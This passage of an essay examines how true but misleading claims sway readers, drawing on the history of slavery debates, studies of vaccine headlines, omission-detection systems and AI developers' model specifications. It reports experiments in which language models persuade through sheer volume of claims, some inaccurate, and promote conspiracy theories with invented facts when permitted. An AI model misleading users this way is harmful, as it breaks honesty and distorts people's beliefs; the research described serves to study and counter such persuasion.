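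Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 managers on a negotiation course. Of these, 52 per cent said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21 per cent said they told outright lies. This survey needs more caution than the experiments because other researchers have challenged data in several papers by co-author Francesca Gino. Her collaborators record who collected the data for their papers on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, where three of the other four co-authors state that she helped collect the data for this survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth did not know.

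Paltering requires an intention to mislead, so most of what campaigners do probably doesn't qualify. Weld believed that his book gave a true picture of slavery. If it made some tortures seem more common than they were, he misled his readers without paltering. Checkers can seldom establish an author's intention, and they don't need to, because they can report the false belief a text encourages without judging the motive.

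The experiment also suggests a way to catch a palter, which is to check whether a statement answers a direct question. The sellers had asked what the buyer would build, and the buyer answered with what he had built before. A program can run the same check on a book. If it searches Weld's book for how many slaves wore iron collars, it will find many statements about collars but none that gives the number.

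### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated how much true but misleading stories matter outside the laboratory. They studied links about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook from January to March 2021, the first months of the American vaccination campaign.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study of vaccine stories shared on Facebook. The researchers reasoned that a story can change behaviour on a large scale only if it is persuasive and many people see it, so they measured both. In randomised experiments, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and tested how each affected the intention to get vaccinated. The reliable predictor of this effect was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful. The researchers then used crowd ratings and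 language software to predict the effects of 13,206 links, and combined each prediction with Facebook's count of the users who had seen the link.

CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that the vaccine links fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got 8.7 million views on Facebook, or 0.3 per cent of the total. Seeing a false claim lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. Facebook had about 233 million American users, or about 27 for every view of a flagged link, so the average effect should have been about 0.06 points (1.5 ÷ 27). The researchers' fuller calculation gave 0.05.

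Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine were less persuasive per view than flagged links, but they got hundreds of millions of views. They lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 points, 46 times as much as the flagged links did.

The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", followed by a mention that a government agency was investigating why. It got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. According to the article, the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never opened it. The headline also omits how many people had been vaccinated. If one in 1,000 people of the doctor's age die each year from any cause, about 38 out of a million would die within two weeks of being vaccinated even if the vaccine were harmless.

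The figure of 46 compares flagged links with unflagged ones, not false stories with true ones, and some unflagged stories may have been false because fact-checkers can't examine everything. The researchers also measured intentions and predicted the effect of most links instead of testing it. Their estimate that up to three million more Americans might have been vaccinated without these stories is even rougher. But the gap is so wide that the main finding would hold even if the errors were large, and a checker who looked only for false claims would have missed most of the harm.

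### Arguing by volume

Conversational AI can produce facts much faster than a newspaper. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model had instructions to argue for a set position using one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, moral appeals or presenting facts and evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

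Models were most persuasive when told to provide information, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims. When instructed to provide information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate.

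The evidence suggests that the model's persuasiveness did not come from its false claims. When the researchers told another model to use invented facts, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. On the GPT-4o figures, deleting every inaccurate claim would still leave about 15 accurate ones per conversation, all supporting one side. That is about twice as many as the model made under other instructions.

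A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

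Across the 13 groups in the main comparison, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Listeners hardly noticed the errors. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had made things up. But the persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

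*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how much true claims can raise belief in a false conclusion. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. When the researchers allowed the model to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 23 per cent of its main factual claims were false. When they told it to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points, and 6 per cent of those claims were false.

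Part of that drop came from conversations in which the model, keeping to accurate facts, did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its effect. Requiring accuracy is therefore a safeguard, but a model can meet that requirement and still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related.

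### Finding what was left out

The fact-checking site PolitiFact rates a statement "Half True" when it is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context (*Recon, Answer, Verify*, 2025). This rating is especially common for advocacy. In *Half-truths fill the air*, Adair (2012) reported that 32 per cent of PolitiFact's ratings of campaign advertisements were "Half True", compared with 22 per cent of its ratings overall. Advertisements got the two worst ratings, for plain falsehoods, less often than other statements did.

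"Half True" is an awkward label for a machine because it covers both errors and omissions. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a Florida advertisement claiming that Governor Rick Scott had cut education to pay for tax breaks. PolitiFact rated it half true, partly because it was unclear whether the education cuts and the tax breaks were connected. If a program splits the sentence into separate claims, it can mark the cuts "supported" and the connection "not enough evidence", so no claim needs the label "Half True". Splitting doesn't help with the ballots headline, because nothing in it is wrong.

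In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) built TRACER, a system for detecting misleading omissions, and a test set of 15,000 political claims. TRACER matches evidence to a claim, works out what the claim is meant to make people believe, and estimates how much the omitted evidence would change that belief. Tang and colleagues report that adding TRACER to existing fact-checking programs raised their F1 scores on half-true claims by up to 16 points.

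A program can also compare an account with its full source. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What's Left Unsaid?* with 6,000 news previews, each a headline and a picture. One model wrote down what a reader would conclude from the preview alone, then from the whole article. If the two conclusions differed substantially, it labelled the preview misleading. The researchers kept only previews on which two models agreed, and people who checked the labels agreed with more than 94 per cent of them. The researchers then trained a small model, OMGuard, to make the same comparison.

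| Model | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (small) | 42% | 95% | 68% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (small, reasons at length) | 79% | 60% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (large) | 76% | 96% | 86% |
| OMGuard (small, trained for the task) | 88% | 84% | 86% |

Half of the previews in this test were misleading, which is probably a much higher share than in ordinary news. If only one preview in ten were misleading, about 38 per cent of OMGuard's warnings would be correct, compared with 68 per cent of the large model's. The large model may therefore be the better choice for a checker that is supposed to acknowledge when campaigners' facts are right, because it gives fewer false warnings, even though it misses more misleading previews than OMGuard.

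OMGuard can also rewrite a misleading headline, adding at most three words. The ballots headline needed only one, "nine". Li and colleagues found that most misleading previews lacked background like this, and that few changed the whole story. Some misled through the picture, so rewording the headline could not fix them.

Checkers often have no single full source to compare a claim with. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) compares a news story with other outlets' accounts of the same event and looks for important statements that the story leaves out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions into eight types, including missing background, missing comparative data and missing viewpoints. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) has a model write out the missing fact as a sentence. This output is more useful to a checker, who can look up the sentence to find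 out whether the model invented the fact.

Cherry-picked figures have been the hardest to catch. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports F1 scores near zero on the verdict that covers cherry-picking and conflicting evidence, partly because fewer than 7 per cent of the training examples had that label. Systems in the 2025 competition did little better.

The best method may be to search for the strongest evidence against the conclusion, as a capable opponent would. Du Bois did this when he answered Hoffman's mostly accurate death rates with equally high ones from white populations in Naples and elsewhere. A program can do the same by working out what would count against the conclusion and searching for it. But Naples does not appear in Hoffman's tables, so the program would have to come up with other cities on its own. In Li and colleagues' test, by contrast, the missing facts were always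 in the article.

### Can readers set framing aside?

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent of students chose it. Other students were told that 400 people would die under the same programme, and only 22 per cent chose it. Both descriptions are true, so a checker would give them the same verdict, but people may still draw different conclusions from them.

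Some of the framing can also be checked once someone states it explicitly. The headline about the doctor implies that the vaccine killed him, and the right verdict on that causal claim when the story appeared was "not enough evidence". The rest of the framing is mostly a judgment about how much weight each fact deserves, which records can't settle.

People find it hard to ignore what they have already read, even when told to. In 2006 Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 studies of mock jurors who had heard inadmissible evidence. The evidence still tended to affect their verdicts after a judge told them to disregard it, although less so when the judge explained why.

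Active correction seems to work better. After an earlier version of the conspiracy experiment, in which the model had no safeguards, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them and had another copy of it rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but setting aside what they had read would only have returned participants to their starting point, so the rebuttal itself also persuaded them. The rebuttal also dealt with false claims, so the result doesn't show what would undo a misleading impression made by true ones.

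Models may have the same difficulty, since their scores can drift towards one they have been shown, even when they are told to ignore it. But unlike a juror, a program can give the facts to a fresh copy of the model that was never shown the original text.

### Restating the facts and judging again

This makes it possible to measure how much a text's framing matters. Take Fitzhugh's argument that British workers were worse off than American slaves, and the royal commission's finding that women and small children dragged coal carts underground. A checker could proceed as follows:

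1. Show a model Fitzhugh's own text and ask how likely it is that British labourers in 1857 were worse off than slaves in the South.
2. Restate each verified fact in plain words, with its date and source: "In 1842 a royal commission reported that women and young children in some British mines pulled coal carts in harness."
3. Show only these sentences to a fresh copy of the model and ask the same question.
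4. Add the missing context. Parliament banned women, and boys under ten, from working underground later in 1842, fifteen years before Fitzhugh's book. No Southern state had held a comparable inquiry into plantations. Fitzhugh had searched the reports for misery, which affects what his examples are worth.
5. Ask another fresh copy the same question and compare the three answers.

Suppose the answers are 70, 60 and 35 per cent. The wording then accounts for ten points and the omissions for 25. The checker can remove the added facts one at a time to find which mattered most, and show those to the reader. If the three answers are nearly the same, the framing made little difference, and in fairness to Fitzhugh the checker should report that. Each question needs several runs because a model's answers vary between runs.

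Li and colleagues' comparison of previews with articles comes closest to testing this procedure. Nobody seems to have tried the full procedure on moral advocacy. A model may also match a famous passage, even if reworded, to text from its training and draw on the argument that went with it.

A more basic objection is that no restatement is completely neutral. "Young children" leaves out that some were six, and "pulled" sounds milder than "dragged". The same objection applies to the choice of context. Mentioning the 1842 ban helps Britain's defenders, and adding that the government at first appointed only one inspector to enforce it helps Fitzhugh.

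The procedure needs a restatement that both sides accept, not a perfectly neutral one, because it is meant to show whether a judgement depends on wording or gaps that one side would reject. A defender of Fitzhugh and a critic could each strike out words they consider loaded and add the same number of verified facts. If they can't agree on a sentence, the checker can run both versions to see whether the disputed words change the answer. If they do, the checker should report both answers and the words responsible.

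Two opponents can agree on a restatement that leaves out some of the people affected. Clarkson and the Liverpool merchants could have agreed on a fair account of seamen's deaths in the slave trade without mentioning the enslaved Africans. A checker should therefore also list everyone the practice affects and look for evidence about anyone neither side mentioned.

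## What verified facts do for the moral conclusion

An AI that looks up Fitzhugh's mining reports, allows for how he chose them and replaces his loaded words is following a policy. Somebody could defend the policy with this argument:

1. A checker can test some factual premises without trusting the advocate.
2. A premise that passes the test deserves belief, whoever presents it.
3. The checker can allow for selection and framing separately.
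4. So an AI can distrust moral advocacy without ignoring what it reveals.

### Testing the argument

The first step only rules out trusting the advocate. Every check still requires trusting someone. To confirm Green's notice for Squire, a program relies on the printer, the library that kept the newspaper, whoever photographed it and the software that read the photograph. A library technician may make mistakes, but has no reason to make them in Weld's favour, and a copy in another library would probably have different mistakes. The step fails when the advocate also controls the archive, as the British government did with the statements behind the Bryce report.

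The second step is not quite right as it stands, because checks make errors and an advocate's record affects how likely a claim is to have slipped through. Suppose a check passes 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. One campaigner's claims are usually true and another's are usually false:

| Share of the campaigner's claims that are true | Chance that a claim is true after it passes one check | After it passes two independent checks |
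|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 99.97% |
| 20% | 83% | 98.9% |

Who made a claim still matters a good deal after one check. It hardly matters after a second, provided that the second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first, as it would if both used the same bad scan of a document. A campaigner's poor record is therefore a reason to check his claims twice, but not to reject a claim that has passed both checks.

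The third step is difficult because campaigners seldom reveal how widely they searched, so nobody knows how large the allowance for selection should be. A reader who dislikes the conclusion can always assume a very large search, and so ignore the evidence while appearing careful. The checker can best prevent this by publishing its assumption about the size of the search and applying it to both sides. If it treats Weld's extracts as the worst of many thousands, it should treat Fitzhugh's the same way unless it has evidence that he searched less. When it can't estimate the size of the search, it should give a range of answers, which may be wide.

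Allowing for selection also changes only what a reader infers from a case, not the facts of the case. Micajah Ricks burnt the woman's face regardless of how many newspapers the Grimké sisters read. Framing is harder to deal with because even a neutral restatement involves choices. A checker can reduce the influence of framing but probably can't remove it.

The conclusion is only that an AI *can* do all this, and present systems still fail too often to find the right source. A more lasting worry is that campaigns decide which facts are available to check. If AIs give credit for verified facts, organisations with money will supply more of them, and the AIs will have the most verified facts about the causes with the most researchers. Clarkson could count the dead sailors but not the Africans who died on the way to the coast, because no official had listed them. An AI can look for facts that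 no campaign has submitted, but this only partly solves the problem, because it can find only what somebody recorded.

Ignoring campaigners would be worse, because people with no stake in a question often have no reason to spend months searching records. Shipowners had been filing muster rolls for forty years when Clarkson asked to see them, and apparently nobody had used them to count deaths in the slave trade.

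### When both sides have their facts right

Checking facts can't show which side is right when both sides cite true ones. One example comes from Britain's abolition of slavery in the West Indies, which took effect in August 1834. Most colonies made former slaves keep working for their old masters as largely unpaid "apprentices" until 1838, but Antigua freed them at once.

The American Anti-Slavery Society sent James Thome and J. Horace Kimball to see the results of emancipation. Thome was the Kentuckian who later had little cruelty to report to Weld from his own experience. The two men wrote in 1838 that Antigua was peaceful and that the freed people were working steadily. Defenders of slavery pointed instead to Jamaica, where sugar production fell by about half after 1838.

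Both claims were broadly true, because conditions on the two islands differed. Antigua had little unused land, so most freed people had to go on working for the planters. In Jamaica, many were able to farm for themselves and chose to do so. Sugar production fell there partly because people who now had a choice preferred other work. Whether this was a failure depends on whether one cares more about the sugar or the choice. Production figures can't settle that, but they do show that the two sides were not really contradicting each other about what had happened.

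Facts can also limit which moral views are consistent with a conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that ending the British slave trade would cost the country £1 million a year and save 40,000 Africans a year from being shipped as slaves, which is £25 a person. Someone who accepts both figures and weighs the cost against the benefit can support the trade only if he values an African's freedom at less than £25.

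The calculation could persuade only people who gave Africans' freedom some value and had not realised how small that value had to be. Weld would have refused to make it, because he thought no sum of money could justify enslaving anyone. A merchant who gave Africans' freedom no value would not care whether the number was 40,000 or 400,000.

### When people already know the facts

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 1750s. He didn't need crew lists or a plan of the *Brooks* because he had seen the trade himself. Although he was deeply religious, he had no moral scruples about it at the time, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. His case suggests that knowing the facts isn't enough to make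 someone object.

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens a lecture on British abolition with his case. She argues that people who benefit from a practice are biased judges of it, and that moral argument alone seldom corrects them. In her account, British opinion changed because a social movement petitioned, boycotted and protested, and because the slaves themselves resisted, which made it harder for the powerful to ignore their claims. She also treats emancipation as an experiment that tested the planters' predictions.

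One empire's history is weak evidence for a general theory of moral progress. Elsewhere, slavery ended by revolution, as in Haiti, or after a civil war, as in the United States. But neither case suggests that verified facts would have been enough to end it.

Nigel Pleasants, another philosopher, starts from the fact that for most of history, people accepted slavery as a natural and unavoidable part of life. Radical moral criticism became widespread only towards the end of the eighteenth century, and within about a hundred years the main slave systems had gone. Pleasants argues that the abolitionists' moral arguments could not have ended slavery alone, because people also had to be able to see a workable alternative, above all wage labour.

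If Pleasants is right, an AI helping someone judge a practice should check claims about the alternatives as carefully as claims about the harm. For a hesitant reader in 1838, evidence from Antigua may have been more useful than more evidence of iron collars. Clarkson seems to have understood this, since he filled his chest with African produce as well as shackles.

Other people knew enough to ask questions and chose not to. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams calls this affected ignorance, which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. An investor in slave voyages who left the room whenever a captain began to describe one would be a clear case. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown describes something similar on a larger scale, saying that the British campaign brought into view things that everybody knew but preferred not to think about.

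Moody-Adams uses the idea of affected ignorance against the common excuse that people in slaveholding societies could not have known better. According to Benson's *Culture and Responsibility*, she argues that the usual evidence of a culture's blindness may show only that its members chose to be ignorant. Botting (2015), in *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions*, also rejects the excuse, but he bases people's responsibility on their membership of groups that act together.

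That dispute is about blame, which a fact-checker doesn't have to assign. But it helps to know whether people lacked information or avoided it, because more information is much more likely to help those who lacked it. Some of the evidence for avoidance can be checked. In July 1835 a crowd in Charleston burned abolitionist pamphlets taken from the post office, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. People don't suppress discussion of a question they have never thought about, so these acts show that slaveholders knew of the abolitionists' case. But slaveholders also feared that the pamphlets would start revolts, so the suppression doesn't show that they secretly believed that case.

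An AI could make affected ignorance harder to excuse, because someone who can check a disturbing claim in a minute has little reason to say he had no way of knowing. It could also make avoidance easier, because a user can ask for a summary without the upsetting details, or stop reading once he sees that both sides have evidence. A checker can reduce this avoidance by reporting which facts both sides accept before describing what they dispute.

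Neither approach would have helped with the Virginians Summers described. They accepted the golden rule and knew that slaves suffered, but it never occurred to them that the rule covered slaves, and they gave the suffering no moral weight.

### Records kept by the powerful

The policy credits premises that pass a check, and checks rely heavily on records, which the people harmed by a practice often have no chance to create. In Southern courts, Black people generally could not testify against white people. The South Carolina statute that let an owner clear himself by his own oath applied when no white person had been present. A historian who accepts only what a court recorded would therefore miss beatings that the slaveholders' law kept out of the record.

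The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot identified four stages at which gaps, or "silences", enter history. Teaching material from CUNY (the City University of New York) lists them as making sources, assembling archives, writing narratives and judging what is significant. A program that reads every surviving newspaper can help with the later stages, for instance by finding notices that no historian has used, but it can't recover accounts that were never written, such as what the woman Ricks burned would have written about him.

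*Building better archival futures by recognizing epistemic injustice* makes the same complaint about colonial archives, which mostly reflect the authorities' views. openDemocracy's *Listening to the enslaved* points to a partial exception, the records of courts that heard evidence from enslaved people. These records preserve words that would otherwise be lost, though a witness whose owner was in the courtroom can't have felt free to say everything.

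These gaps matter because they tend to favour one side. Suppose that on a group of plantations, slaves attacked overseers 100 times and overseers illegally beat slaves 100 times. If the surviving papers mention 80 of the attacks and five of the beatings, someone who counts only the documented incidents will conclude that attacks were sixteen times as common as illegal beatings, even if every document is accurate.

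Miranda Fricker (2007) explains why the obvious remedy, listening to the victims, often fails too. A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer's prejudice leads him to give her less credibility than she deserves. In Fricker's opening example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her boyfriend, but the boyfriend's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." The father would probably have said that he was only asking for evidence, and an AI that rejected every undocumented account could say the same.

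A small prejudice against witnesses can greatly distort a hearer's conclusion when there are many of them. Suppose four people independently describe a flogging, and each is three times as likely to do so if it happened as if it didn't. Together, their accounts multiply the odds that it happened by 81. A prejudiced hearer who thinks each person is only one and a half times as likely to describe it if it happened multiplies the odds by about 5. If he thinks they are just as likely to describe it either way, more witnesses like them will not change his mind.

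Doubting a witness is not always unjust. Fricker's definition requires prejudice, and readers who learned that James Williams had given false names had a good reason to trust him less. Prejudice and good reason can be hard to tell apart. In 1845 Frederick Douglass published the story of his life as a slave in Maryland, naming his owners, partly because audiences doubted that such a fluent speaker had ever been a slave. A. C. C. Thompson, a white man who had known him there, wrote to a newspaper that the book was false and that the Frederick he remembered was too uneducated to have written it. Thompson had some grounds for this, having known Douglass only as a young slave, but he evidently did not consider what Douglass might have learned since. Thompson's claim to have known him also confirmed that Douglass had been a slave, and Douglass publicly thanked him for it.

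The policy can withstand this objection if it includes a rule about unchecked testimony. A checker must not treat "not enough evidence" as "refuted", and should give almost no weight to the absence of a record where none could be expected. The checker can still test testimony without records, by seeing whether independent witnesses agree or whether an account contains details that only someone who was there would know, as Jim's account of his owners did.

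Fricker's remedy is for hearers to raise the credibility they give a speaker to make up for their prejudice. There is no formula for how much to raise it, and hearers who raise it too far can be misled, as Whittier and his colleagues were by Williams, whom they were eager to believe. An AI's designers can at least measure its prejudice by giving it the same account many times, attributed to an overseer, a slave, a merchant or nobody, and comparing how credible it rates each version. A single low rating proves little, because the model could have had a proper reason for it. A consistent gap of ten points across hundreds of accounts would be hard to explain except by prejudice, unless the witnesses' positions gave them different opportunities to know what happened or different motives to lie. An overseer accused of a beating has a motive to lie, so the designers would need to use accounts in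 which nobody has anything to gain.

### When no fact is in dispute

Some moral arguments don't depend on any disputed fact. Weld, for example, argued that slavery is wrong even when the master is kind. A program could check his factual premises in a few seconds and mark them "supported". Calhoun would have agreed with most of those premises and disagreed with Weld only about the moral one.

This makes fact-checking less important, and a checker should be careful not to hide that. If an AI answers a question about the morality of slavery with ten pages of verified figures on food and clothing, readers may conclude that the answer depends on how well masters fed their slaves, which is what Weld's opponents wanted to argue about. A better answer would state in two sentences that the facts are agreed and then name the disputed premise.

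Even so, checking factual premises helps in most arguments, first by exposing the false ones. Jarvis published a refutation of the 1840 census figures on Black insanity that anyone could repeat. People went on citing the figures, but they had to ignore his refutation to do so, and nobody who had read it could cite them honestly.

Verified premises are also harder to dismiss as propaganda. Even a Southerner who disliked Weld and reasonably refused to take his word about iron collars had no good reason to disbelieve his own newspaper. Calling Weld a fanatic did not change what De Yampert had engraved on the boy's collar. Likewise, abolitionists had to admit that women and children had dragged coal carts, however much they disliked Fitzhugh. Those who admitted it could reply that this was a reason to free miners from such work, not a reason to enslave anyone.

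Once the facts are settled, people also have to defend whatever they still disagree about. Someone who accepts the facts about slavery and still supports it needs a moral premise that would justify it, and he may not like having to state that premise. Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, stated his openly at Savannah in March 1861. He said the new government rested on what he called the truth that Black people were not the equals of white people and that slavery was their natural condition. He compared this to Galileo's discoveries.

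The comparison with Galileo treats a moral premise as a scientific finding. Stephens made a claim about human abilities, which evidence has refuted. He also claimed that people with greater abilities may own people with lesser ones. That would not follow even if the first claim were true, and few of his white listeners would have accepted it as a rule for dealing with one another. Stating a premise openly can expose another false factual claim inside it, or a moral rule that its defenders don't apply consistently.

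None of this forces agreement. Someone can hear every false premise refuted, accept every true one and still be wrong about who counts.

### What AI developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out when a model should give an answer and when it should stay neutral. The October 2025 version distinguishes factual questions from moral ones (OpenAI, 2025). For a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, a model should rely on evidence from reliable sources. For a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually describe the laws, norms and cultural views involved "without taking a stance". OpenAI makes an exception for "fundamental human rights violations". For example, a model asked whether slavery should be legal should clearly answer that slavery is wrong.

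The same version prohibits models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, including by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". On sensitive topics, they should also avoid subjective terms unless quoting or citing someone. So OpenAI doesn't want its models to try to win users over as campaigners do with readers, although users can still get a one-sided argument by asking for one.

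OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October it reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should still approach questions objectively by default. A user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it infers that they want to hear it. This matters for moral advocacy because a campaigner who asks about his own cause usually makes it obvious which answer he wants.

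In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates facts from values in a similar way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral wording and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reserve applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly even if it is unwelcome to some people, and the rules on neutrality do not excuse "false balance". Claude also must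 not create a false impression through true statements or selective emphasis, a rule that covers paltering.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had instructed Claude to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its holders would accept the description. This resembles the test of finding a wording that both sides would accept. In Anthropic's own evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 per cent and above OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89 per cent. All these models are now old. The scores measure how evenly a model treats the two sides, so a model could score well while getting the facts wrong for both.

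Models don't always follow the rules their companies publish. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). On OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Spec rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover every kind of behaviour in the Spec, so they don't measure how well the models separate facts from contested values.

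Deciding which moral questions are contested is harder. "Should slavery be legal?" is an easy example today, but in 1839 it would have seemed much more like the question about euthanasia, because slavery was legal in half the country and senators defended it. OpenAI's 2025 rules tell models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", and slavery was widely accepted in Charleston. OpenAI acknowledges the risk in the same passage, where it says that a model may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong. Its exception for human rights violations would do less for people whose rights most others still deny than it does for people whose rights almost everyone now recognises.

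The rules about facts depend much less on what most people believe. A model following them in the 1840s might have declined to tell a planter's son whether slavery was wrong. But if he had asked about the evidence, it would still have had to say that Ricks's notice was genuine and that the census figures on insanity were not.
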